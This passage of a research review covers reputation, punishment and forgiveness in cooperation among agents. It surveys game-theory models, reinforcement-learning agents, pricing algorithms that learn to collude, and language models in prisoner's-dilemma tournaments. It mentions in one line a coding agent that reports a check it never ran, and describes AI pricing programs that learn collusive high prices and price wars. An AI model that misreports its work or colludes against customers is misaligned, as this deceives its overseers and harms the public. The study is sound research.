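Gossip makes agents agree, but their shared opinion may be wrong. If D adopts C's opinion of B, D will approve of C's refusal to help and the two won't come into conflict, but B will still lose help over a request it never saw. If C adopts D's opinion instead, B suffers no harm. An agent that hears conflicting opinions can also choose to help. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* finds that cooperation can stay high if agents follow their own or their friends' opinions and help when these differ.

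Another remedy is to replace the two labels with a score, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. For example, observers might take a point from a colleague for each apparent refusal and stop helping it only after it had lost three. One missed request would then lower the colleague's score without changing how anyone behaved. But a less sensitive score weakens the incentive to help. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that when reputations respond less to behaviour, help must be worth more relative to its cost for cooperation to be stable.

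Under a more lenient norm called Generous Scoring, observers always label a helper good and sometimes label a refuser good too. When assessment errors are negligible, they label a refuser good with probability 1 − c/b, which is 80% in the helping game. This is also the classical limit for generous tit-for-tat. Both rules leave an agent with the same payoff whether it helps or refuses.

Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, consider restoring a bad agent's reputation once a good agent has refused to help it. This raises cooperation by limiting the damage from accidental failures to help, but it also benefits agents that always refuse to help. Cooperation therefore needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than when bad agents must earn their reputation back.

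### What observers can miss without disagreeing

Information can be incomplete even if agents agree about everyone's reputation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares several ways this can happen. It starts with a norm under which a donor's new label depends on what it did and on the recipient's reputation. The label lasts until the donor next has to decide whether to help someone, and on average the donor needs help once before then. A good label therefore adds b to the donor's average payoff, while helping subtracts c, so agents help if b > c.

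Suppose observers see only one act in four and leave the donor's label unchanged when they see nothing. Helping then has only a 25% chance of affecting the donor's label, but each label lasts four times as long. In the helping game, a good label is then worth 20 instead of 5, so the expected reward for helping is still a quarter of 20, or 5. The condition is therefore still b > c, and cooperation doesn't fall.

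D did this when it left B's reputation alone. The practice is harmless if all observers miss the same events, but the result fails if they form separate opinions, because these differ more as each agent sees less. Kim and Murase report an earlier finding that when opinions become completely independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it. The result also requires agents to stay in the team for a long time. An agent that will leave soon may never get a chance to repair a bad reputation, so it has little reason to help.

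Reputations can also fade. In a model that Kim and Murase take from Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, donors and observers know the recipient's reputation with probability q_f and otherwise treat it as unknown. Full cooperation requires donors to help agents with unknown reputations, but then refusers also get help whenever nobody knows theirs. A good reputation is worth only q_f × b, so agents help if

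q_f × b > c

In the helping game, agents must know each other's reputations more than 20% of the time. The learning agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) follow a similar rule, treating a partner as good when they can't see its reputation.

Observers may also believe that an agent helped when it refused, as when a coding agent reports a check that it never ran. If observers recognise a refusal with probability q_p, an agent that refuses loses its good label only with that probability, and the condition becomes q_p × b > c.

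A missed request does the opposite, and it counts as an implementation error in Kim and Murase's model if observers see the silence but not its cause. An agent that is willing to help succeeds with probability q, so its willingness costs qc on average and raises its chance of a good label by q. A good label is worth qb, because other agents will miss some of its requests too. Agents remain willing if q × qb > qc, which simplifies to

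qb > c

The threshold in the helping game is again 20%, but missed requests hurt reputations and earnings even when q is well above it. The share of agents with a good reputation is 1/(2 − q). At q = 0.9, 9% of agents have a bad reputation at any time, although all of them were willing to help colleagues with good reputations. Agents earn an average of 3.27 a round, compared with 3.60 if they all ignored reputations and always tried to help.

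*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* combines missed requests with other errors. Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, cooperation is stable if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ) × q × (1 − ε)]

where μ is again the chance of assigning the wrong label and ε is the chance of mistaking a refusal for help. If q = 0.9, μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, help must be worth at least 1.37 times its cost. At those rates of the other two errors, q could fall to about 0.25 before cooperation became unstable in the helping game. Stern Judging therefore tolerates as much error as Simple Standing when agents share their opinions, and its poor results come from disagreement.

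### When costly punishment helps

So far, agents have punished a bad colleague only by refusing to help it. Kim and Murase also let a donor give up α of its own payoff to reduce a bad agent's payoff by β. For example, an agent might spend time on a complaint that gets a bad colleague's access restricted. In the helping game, suppose the complaint lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the colleague's by 4.

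| What goes wrong | Accuracy needed without costly punishment | Accuracy needed with it | Is it worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers miss an act and leave the label unchanged | Any above 0% | Any above 0% | Not needed |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | 20% | 11% | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | 20% | 11% | Yes |
| A willing donor misses the request | 20% | Any | No |

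When reputations fade, a good one protects an agent from losing both b and β, so the condition becomes q_f × (b + β) > max(c, α). The threat of punishment barely lowers payoffs, because everyone helps and agents hardly ever have to carry it out. Kim and Murase compare the best policy to the legal principle of innocent until proven guilty. Agents should help a colleague whose reputation is unknown and punish one only if they know its reputation is bad.

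When requests go missing, the threat of punishment again keeps agents willing to help, but willing agents often get bad reputations by accident, and their colleagues then have to punish them. This lowers the average payoff from 3.27 to 2.86 at q = 0.9, and from 1.33 to −0.17 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.5, the agents would therefore do better if nobody helped or punished anyone. Costly punishment is a poor response to silence unless observers can tell that the colleague saw the request.

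### Uncertain reputations in a human network

People can respond to someone's bad reputation by avoiding them. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* with 384 students in groups of 12. Each group played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 25 rounds. Players chose one action that applied to everyone they were linked to, and could see the other players' last five actions. In some groups, each action had a 15% chance of being reversed, and players couldn't see what others had intended. Players could also cut or propose links, with about 9% of pairs getting the chance each round in slow networks and 50% in fast ones.

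The table shows the share of all possible pairs that were linked and in which both players meant to cooperate.

| Network | Reliable actions | 15% of actions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25.5% | 14.4% |
| Fast | 28.5% | 19.8% |

Uncertainty made players less likely to retaliate by defecting after their neighbours defected. In fast networks, it also made them less likely to cut links with players who had poor records and more likely to propose new links to them. These changes were not statistically significant in slow networks, where a player who gave a defector the benefit of the doubt might be stuck with them for a long time.

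Giving people the benefit of the doubt protected some unlucky cooperators, but it also let defectors stay connected to them. In fast networks, players who had cooperated in the first round tended to link up with each other, but only when there was no uncertainty. With uncertainty, players were also more likely to defect after building up a good record, presumably because others might take the defection for an accident. The players knew when the computer had reversed their own actions, so the experiment is closer to a machine crash than to a missed request.

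Noise can make people punish more. In *The cost of noise*, players contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish each other, but the punishment was unreliable. With high noise, the chance that a player punished someone rose from 35% to 53%, and average payoffs fell from 10.1 to 5.6 per round. An agent may punish less when it doubts the evidence but more when it doubts that its punishment will work.

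### Judging a stranger by a few past actions

Tracking everyone's current reputation takes a lot of information, and an agent may know only a few things about a stranger. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which agents see a small random sample of a new partner's past actions. A few agents follow fixed rules regardless of their interests, and their presence is enough to undermine several earlier theories of cooperation among strangers.

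They find essentially one way to sustain full cooperation. Agents cooperate if they see no defections in the sample, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes defect if they see exactly one. If agents always excused a single defection, a partner could defect occasionally and rarely be caught twice in the same small sample. If they always punished it and sampled two or more actions, each defection would provoke at least two more on average, and defection would spread through the population.

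This works if an agent gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, which gives it a reason to treat likely defectors differently. In the helping game, refusing saves 1 in both cases. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation is then still an equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about records that count an agent's past defections. Agents can tolerate a certain number of defections to allow for noise, but the method fails in games like the helping game.

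Missed requests can also make a willing agent look unwilling. At q = 0.9, a willing agent has a 1% chance of showing two or more silences in a sample of two, but a 26% chance in a sample of ten. The cutoff of two therefore suits small samples or very reliable channels.

One way to make cooperation stable in the helping game is to show observers only whether both agents helped each other, not who failed to. An agent that expects its partner to refuse then expects a failed exchange on its record whatever it does, so it gains nothing by helping. It therefore has a reason to refuse that partner while still helping everyone else. In this game, the method works if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper gives up. It also suits missed requests, because observers don't have to decide who was at fault.

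The other option is to show how an agent treated partners that helped it and hide how it treated partners that refused. Heller and Mohlin prove that this can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, because agents can refuse to help a partner that refused without harming their own record. In the earlier example, C could then have refused B without D holding it against C, provided the record also showed that B had refused. But if B had tried to help C, the record would show C refusing a helpful colleague, and C would be held responsible for acting on its misreading of B's silence.

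## What reinforcement-learning agents learn about retaliation

People designed the rules described so far, from tit-for-tat to the chip scheme. An agent can also learn how to treat its partners through reinforcement learning, by trying different actions and gradually favouring those that earn the most reward. Since 2017, researchers have built learning agents that follow a designed rule about when to retaliate. They have also trained agents without one and looked for signs that the agents had learned to retaliate on their own.

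### Tit-for-tat in complicated games

Tit-for-tat is easy to follow in the helping game, where an agent either helps or doesn't. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, no single move may count as a refusal, so an agent has nothing obvious to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat for such games. ("Markov" refers to games in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the players' moves.)

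The agent learns two policies by playing practice games against a copy of itself. It learns a selfish policy from games in which each player tries to maximise its own reward, and a cooperative policy from games in which each tries to maximise the two players' total reward.

When the agent meets a real partner, it starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game from the actual move and from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's reward is what the partner gained by cheating, and the agent adds it to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

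Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, a game in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table's third column compares a strategy's score against a player who always defects with what another constant defector would have scored against that player. The last column shows how much more a strategy's partner scores by always cooperating than by always defecting.

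| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger did no better than pure selfishness because it treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection. Two cooperative agents that trained separately may take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger would respond to that difference by defecting permanently. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent instead checks whether an unexpected move made the partner better off, so harmless differences add nothing to the debt on average.

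Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent to play Coins against different partners. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with one that used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both players earned more. They could not repeat this result in their other test game, a version of Pong, because training there was unstable.

The agent has to see its partner's moves and the situation in which the partner made them, but an asker can't see its colleague's inbox. In the helping game, the agent would assume the colleague had seen every request, so each silence would add 1, the amount a colleague saves by refusing, to the colleague's debt. With a threshold of 3, the fourth silence would trigger a punishment. A colleague that always refused would reach that point in four rounds, and a willing colleague with q = 0.9 after about 40. Nothing the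 willing colleague did in the meantime would reduce its debt, whereas Au and Nau's program restarts its count when a partner returns to its usual behaviour.

### Judging a partner by results

For games in which an agent can't see what its partner does, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a simpler rule. The agent learns the same two policies but chooses between them by looking only at its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold T and defects while it is below:

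T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the average reward the agent earns when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is what it earns by cooperating with a defector. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the helping game with q = 0.9, an asker earns 3.6 a round if both agents try to help, and loses 0.9 a round if only the asker does. With α = 0.2, the threshold for the asker's average earnings is 0.8 × 3.6 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 2.7. The asker doesn't have to interpret each silence, because the 3.6 already accounts for one request in ten going missing. But a selfish colleague could ignore just under 20% of the requests it saw and still keep the asker's average above 2.7, so α is also the share of refusals that the asker tolerates.

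The rule works only if the asker knows how reliable the channel is. If the colleague's inbox got worse and missed 30% of requests, the asker's average would drift down towards 2.6, and the asker would start to retaliate against a colleague that was as willing to help as before.

An agent using this rule returns to cooperation when its average reward recovers, and a partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". Unlike with contrite tit-for-tat, a colleague that keeps helping will repair the relationship without knowing which request it missed. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner always cooperates, both players earn the full cooperative reward in the long run.

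Two agents that both follow the rule may be less patient with each other. Suppose A and B both use a threshold of 2.7, and B misses A's request in round 1.

| Round | A | B | A's average so far | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helps | misses the request | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | refuses | helps | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | refuses | refuses | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A's refusal in round 2 brings B's average below the threshold, but the help A receives isn't enough to bring A's average back above the threshold. From round 3, both refuse and earn nothing, so their averages can only fall. The proof doesn't rule this out, because B stops cooperating.

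A fixed threshold is especially likely to flag a cooperator wrongly at the start of a game, when one piece of bad luck can dominate the average. In their experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore let the threshold change over time. The agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators, finds a low percentile (such as the 10th) of the rewards they have earned by each point in the game, and uses that in place of ρ_CC. A lower percentile or a larger α produces fewer false accusations but more undetected defectors.

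Peysakhovich and Lerer's main test was a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on each side and are worth 1 point, or 3 once they have matured and reached the other side. The pair scores the most when each agent leaves the young fish to mature for its neighbour. An agent that catches few mature fish can't tell whether its neighbour took the young ones or few fish appeared, much as an asker can't tell a refusal from a missed request. They trained 50 pairs of selfish agents and 50 pairs of cooperative ones. Agents that judged by results kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

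Judging by results failed when harm was rare but large. In the version of Pong that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the two players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. In a risky variant, the opponent has a 10% chance of losing 20 points after each score and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2 points.

| Game and strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating |
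|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong, judging by results | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, judging by results | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule of judging a partner by results did at least as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat on every measure. In the risky variant, an agent using the simpler rule could go a long time without noticing a defector, and in games of 1,000 steps its partner did better by defecting. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat still deterred defection because it responds to the partner's expected gain from a move, without waiting for the harm to happen.

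Refusing to test software is more like risky Pong. If only one release in twenty has a serious fault, a colleague could skip the tests many times before an asker that watched only for failed releases noticed. The asker would do better to count the help itself as its reward, as the helping game does. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about results with evidence about intentions.

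### Price wars that algorithms discovered

The best-known evidence that agents can discover retaliation for themselves comes from a 2020 experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) describe and repeat in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Two simulated firms competed by setting prices. Each used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run earnings for each action in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices the firms had charged last time, which gave 225 situations. The programs often chose prices at random early in training and did so less and less as it continued.

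The two programs' prices settled well above the competitive level. Calvano and his colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other lowered its price too, and within a few periods both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a system of rewards and punishments that the programs had learned without instruction.

In that experiment, each program could see the other's price. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) used a version of Green and Porter's market, where a low price may be due to either cheating or weak demand. Q-learning programs again learned to collude if they had enough time. A low market price set off a price war whether a firm had cheated or demand had fallen. The price war was harsh at first and then gradually faded. The programs therefore punished rivals that had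 done nothing wrong, as firms must do to deter cheating, according to Green and Porter's theory.

If this interpretation is right, learning agents can find a workable response to ambiguous evidence without anyone designing it. They punish innocent agents for a while and then return to cooperation. But prices that fall and recover may look like punishment without deterring anyone.

### Is it really punishment?

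Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market from the 2020 experiment, then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. They found the same behavior as Calvano's group. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This cooperative move helps the rival, but in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price from an average of about 1.78 to 1.51. Prices then recovered just as they did after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported similar price wars after price rises. This result alone doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule could in theory punish every departure from an agreed price, but it makes the price war look less like a response to cheating.

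The recovery was also weak evidence. Once learning is off, the two programs' tables determine every later price. In 914 pairs, prices settled into the same pattern from all 225 possible situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices recovered 70% of the time, although they took longer.

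A program that had learned how to use punishment should also avoid undercutting a rival that punishes. When the trained programs met a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods, and it never cooperated with them again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two real punishment rules by hand in the same table format, and both worked, so the tables were large enough to hold such a rule.

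The programs' coordination was also specific to the partner they had trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while programs matched with a partner from another pair averaged 0.13. Calvano's group had seen a similar drop with new partners, but they let the programs keep learning, and coordination partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

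Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated whether cheating would have been profitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano's interpretation predicts. But a program that planned its whole sequence of prices around its partner's responses could have increased its profit by an average of 17.5%. In five pairs that they trained to the 2020 experiment's stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%. They argue that prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found the better strategy.

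This is strong evidence against treating a price that falls and recovers as a sign of deterrence. But it covers only one market and one simple kind of learner, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not audit the 2021 experiment with hidden demand. A useful check of that experiment would be to test whether an unexpectedly high market price also starts a price war.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, take the opposite view of Q-learning programs. They assume, based on the 2020 evidence, that the programs really do punish rivals. They then penalise a program during training if it behaves differently after a rival defects than after a rival cooperates. This substantially reduced collusion, but it doesn't prove that punishment had been keeping prices high. Their method also steers the programs towards competitive prices in another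 way, and penalising every reaction to a rival could break up a learned pattern that never deterred defection. The penalty would be a poor way to prevent retaliation spirals between colleagues, because an asker that treated helpful and silent colleagues alike would give them no reason to help.

The audit gives an asker reason to be cautious about agents that trained together. Two such agents may seem to reciprocate sensibly, helping each other reliably and withholding help after an unanswered request, but they might also withhold help after an unexpected favour or stop cooperating when one of them is replaced. Testing them only with unanswered requests would not reveal these problems.

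### Learning to obey a threat but not to make one

Language models can also learn from rewards, and they start with far more knowledge than agents that begin with an empty table. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small models to set prices, then tested whether the models would punish a rival that cheated. The researchers copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and kept the random choices the same in both markets. Any difference in the other firm's later prices should be a response to the cut.

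Most of their runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows how it played against a copy of itself after training with different rivals. Tran and Yu count a run as enforcing high prices if the copies kept prices high, followed a 10% price cut with a cut of their own, and made the original cut unprofitable.

| Rival during training | Prices against a copy of itself | Usual response to a 10% cut | Runs that enforced high prices |
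|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the competitive level | None | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Slightly above the monopoly level | None | 0 of 3 |
| A firm that often cheats | Usually slightly above the monopoly level | Matches the cut | 4 of 9 |

The model that trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high because undercutting had brought retaliation, but it didn't learn to retaliate itself. When a copy of the model undercut it, it did nothing, and the copy gained. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model had never needed to respond to a cut.

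The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods. A price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods, but the model did not learn to start one unaided in any run. Instead, it learned tit-for-tat, matching the rival's last price, because this was profitable in the next period. When two copies of the model competed, tit-for-tat also enforced high prices as a by-product, but only weakly, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

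According to Tran and Yu, the model didn't learn to use price wars because it tried them too rarely during training to learn how well they worked. In each of the nine runs, it started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to use price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it mostly did so in situations like those where they had forced it to. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience.

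The deterred model and the one that matched price cuts look the same from the outside. In the main examples, pairs of either kind charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An agent asking for help could not tell from a record of smooth cooperation whether a colleague would never retaliate against anyone or would retaliate after the first missed request.

Training could leave a similar gap if every request gets through and every colleague helps, because the agent would never learn how to handle requests that go unanswered. Tran and Yu's results suggest that when a request is first missed, after deployment, the agent's response would depend on habits it had learned for other reasons. However, the models they trained were all small and the markets were simulated.

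### Different ideas of cooperation

Retaliation can start even when both agents see everything and neither is selfish. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that trained separately and learned different norms for sharing the benefits of cooperation.

One of their games is a variation on Coins in which two coins appear at a time. One is a shared coin that the players can collect only by reaching it together. They earn the highest total by always collecting it, but one player gains more from it than the other. The second coin benefits only the player of its colour. An agent that cares only about the total will always go for the shared coin. An agent that also dislikes inequality will want the worse-off player to take its own coin sometimes.

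Stastny and colleagues gave these agents a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat in which each agent defined cooperation by its own norm. Some agents then treated a partner's attempts to make the result fairer as defection and punished them. On a scale from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under one of the norms), agents that cared only about the total scored 0.82 with partners that shared their norm and 0.12 with partners that disliked inequality.

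Stastny and colleagues prove that in simple repeated games, two agents that each follow a reasonable norm can end up punishing each other forever. As soon as their norms call for different moves, one agent sees a violation and starts to punish. The other sees the punishment as a violation of its own norm and punishes in return. The proof uses agents that never forgive, so it shows that permanent conflict is possible but not how common it is.

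The same thing could happen over requests for help. If A thinks urgent tests should come before stopping a data leak and B thinks the opposite, B may read A's request for help with the tests, keep working to stop the leak, and see A's retaliation as a new offence.

Stastny and colleagues propose that agents accept several norms. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another norm it accepts. If so, it picks a norm again at random and keeps cooperating. Agents that aimed only to maximise the total payoff scored 0.69 with partners that accepted both norms and 0.12 with partners that accepted only the other norm. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A accepts either norm about data leaks and B accepts only its own, they will end up following B's.

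### Punishing less when punishment fails

If a colleague stays silent however much an asker punishes it, the asker may be wasting its effort. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed agents that take this into account. An agent can fine another but must give up some of its own reward to do so.

Each agent first trains a neural network to find which actions by others would harm it most. If an agent's network rates another agent's action as harmful enough, the agent may fine the other agent, with larger fines for more harmful actions. In one game, an agent that contributed nothing to a common fund received the full fine. An agent that contributed a tenth of the full amount received 79% of that fine, one that contributed a fifth received 70%, and one that contributed everything was not fined.

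The chance of a fine starts at 100% and falls if fines have not been working. The agent divides time into periods and calculates the share of past periods in which the other agent's defections did not decrease. If fines never work, the chance of a fine falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on.

Tang and colleagues also calculated how large fines must be to make contributing worthwhile in a five-player game. Each player can put 1 unit into a fund that triples in value and is shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ (here the size of a fine, not the discount factor), contributing becomes worthwhile when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In simulations, everyone contributed when fines were at least 0.3, even at the highest cost to the punisher that they tried.

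They then tested the method in four games played on a grid. One was Coins. In another, clearing a pile of snow gives every player 6 points but takes 4 from the player who clears it. In a hunting game, players can catch a hare alone for 1 point or hunt a stag with at least one partner for a shared 10. In a foraging game, a few players can take forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries. The table gives the group's total reward.

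| Game | Players | Full method | Untrained network | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting | 4 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 12 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Recognising defection mattered a great deal. Punishing less when punishment failed made almost no difference when the other agents were also learning, because they soon stopped defecting, and mattered only against opponents with fixed behaviour. Against an opponent that always defected, agents with the full method gradually stopped punishing, while agents that punished every defection kept losing reward without changing the opponent's behaviour.

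Missed requests would be hard for this method to handle, because silence does the asker the same harm whether or not the colleague saw the request. At q = 0.9, a willing colleague is silent in about 10% of rounds, and fines can't change that. Tang and colleagues have the agent ignore defection rates below a small limit when it decides whether punishment is failing. If the limit were 5%, the agent would conclude that its fines weren't working and mostly stop punishing the colleague. If it were 15%, the agent would count the 10% silence rate as a success and keep fining the colleague for every missed request. A colleague who always refuses would also escape most fines in the end, so giving up on punishment spares willing and unwilling colleagues alike.

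### Have learning agents fallen into retaliation spirals?

Tran and Yu's experiments contain the clearest examples of something like a retaliation spiral. Of the nine models that trained against a cheating rival, seven kept prices high when they met a copy of themselves. For three of those seven, a forced 10% price cut was still profitable, and the copies passed the cut back and forth, each matching the other's last price. In one run, 77% of the cut remained eight periods later. This resembles two tit-for-tat agents after a missed request, except that the first cut was real and both copies could see it. The other two of the nine models got into a price war with their copies without any forced cut, each undercutting the other.

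Tang and colleagues observed mutual punishment in a comparison method that gave agents extra reward for punishing in line with a group consensus. In Coins, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The cause was a badly chosen reward, not a misunderstanding. This kind of feedback can't start in Tang and colleagues' own method, because the network evaluates only moves in the game and never treats a fine as a defection.

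The price wars in Calvano and colleagues' 2021 experiment began with innocent events but faded, so they were punishment phases rather than spirals. The agents in Stastny and colleagues' game punished each other for their norms and earned very little, but the claim that such punishment can last forever comes from a proof rather than from observing the agents.

None of these experiments varied the chance that a request was seen. Fishery hides the partner's actions completely, and Peysakhovich and Lerer did not compare it with a version where agents could see part of the way across the lake. Tran and Yu varied noise in a trading game for Q-learning programs. At the standard level of noise, a program didn't respond when its rival traded too aggressively, and with a tenth of the noise it responded weakly. But the noise obscured the result of every trade, whereas a missed request removes only one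 message.

Ye came closer by changing which of two pricing programs could observe demand. When both could, and they gave moderate weight to the future, they often charged less when demand was high, which reduced the gain from undercutting each other. When only one could, prices ended up low whatever the demand. Ye attributes this to the program that couldn't observe demand mistaking the other's low prices for cheating. An agent makes the same mistake when it punishes a colleague that missed its request. But the audit of 1,024 pairs is a reason to check whether such a program would respond the same way to any unfamiliar price.

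So no one has directly tested, with learning agents, the calculation that two tit-for-tat agents stop helping each other after about 15 rounds at q = 0.9. Tran and Yu's method would suit such a test. Researchers could train agents at several values of q, copy a running game and delete a single request from the copy. If help then stopped for good in the copy but continued in the original, the missed request would be the cause. They could also add an unexpected favour to another copy to see whether the agents were responding to silence or to anything unusual.

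## How language-model agents punish, apologise and forgive

Most AI agents that ask each other for help run on general-purpose language models not trained to play any particular game. Researchers have tested how these models react when a partner fails to cooperate, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas where the prompt describes what each player did.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments, most of them against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored 0.

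The last tournament included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All three models nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed widely after a defection.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting its partner | Cooperates after mutual defection | Partner's payoff from always defecting | Rounds to recover from a missed request |
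|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 1.9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 1.6 | 45 |

The last two columns show what these rates would imply if each model responded only to the previous round. The recovery times are averages for two copies of a model, one of which misses a request without knowing it. Claude 3 Haiku would recover quickly, but a partner that always defected against it could earn slightly more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash would deter defectors, but would take dozens of rounds to recover after a willing colleague missed a request.

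These recovery times are probably overestimates, because the rates combine first defections with later ones, and a model may be more patient with a partner that has a good record. The rates also depend on the opponents. In an earlier tournament made up mostly of classic strategies, GPT-4o-mini cooperated only 16% of the time after being exploited, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 3% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

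One tournament added noise by bringing back, in every phase, a player that moved at random. After being exploited, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 23% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11%. But the prompts still reported every move correctly, so the models faced an erratic opponent, not an unreliable channel.

How much of the past a model sees may also affect its willingness to cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the history in agents' prompts from none to the last 80 rounds and reports that longer recall erodes cooperative intent. A demonstration in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gives an example of brief retaliation. The researchers made an agent's opponent take more than its share in round 6, and the agent retaliated at once. When they made the opponent take much less in round 7, the agent returned to a cooperative level.

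Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, all complete and in words. A model from the same provider turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulation of evolution, high-scoring attitudes then spread through a population of 12 until one took over.

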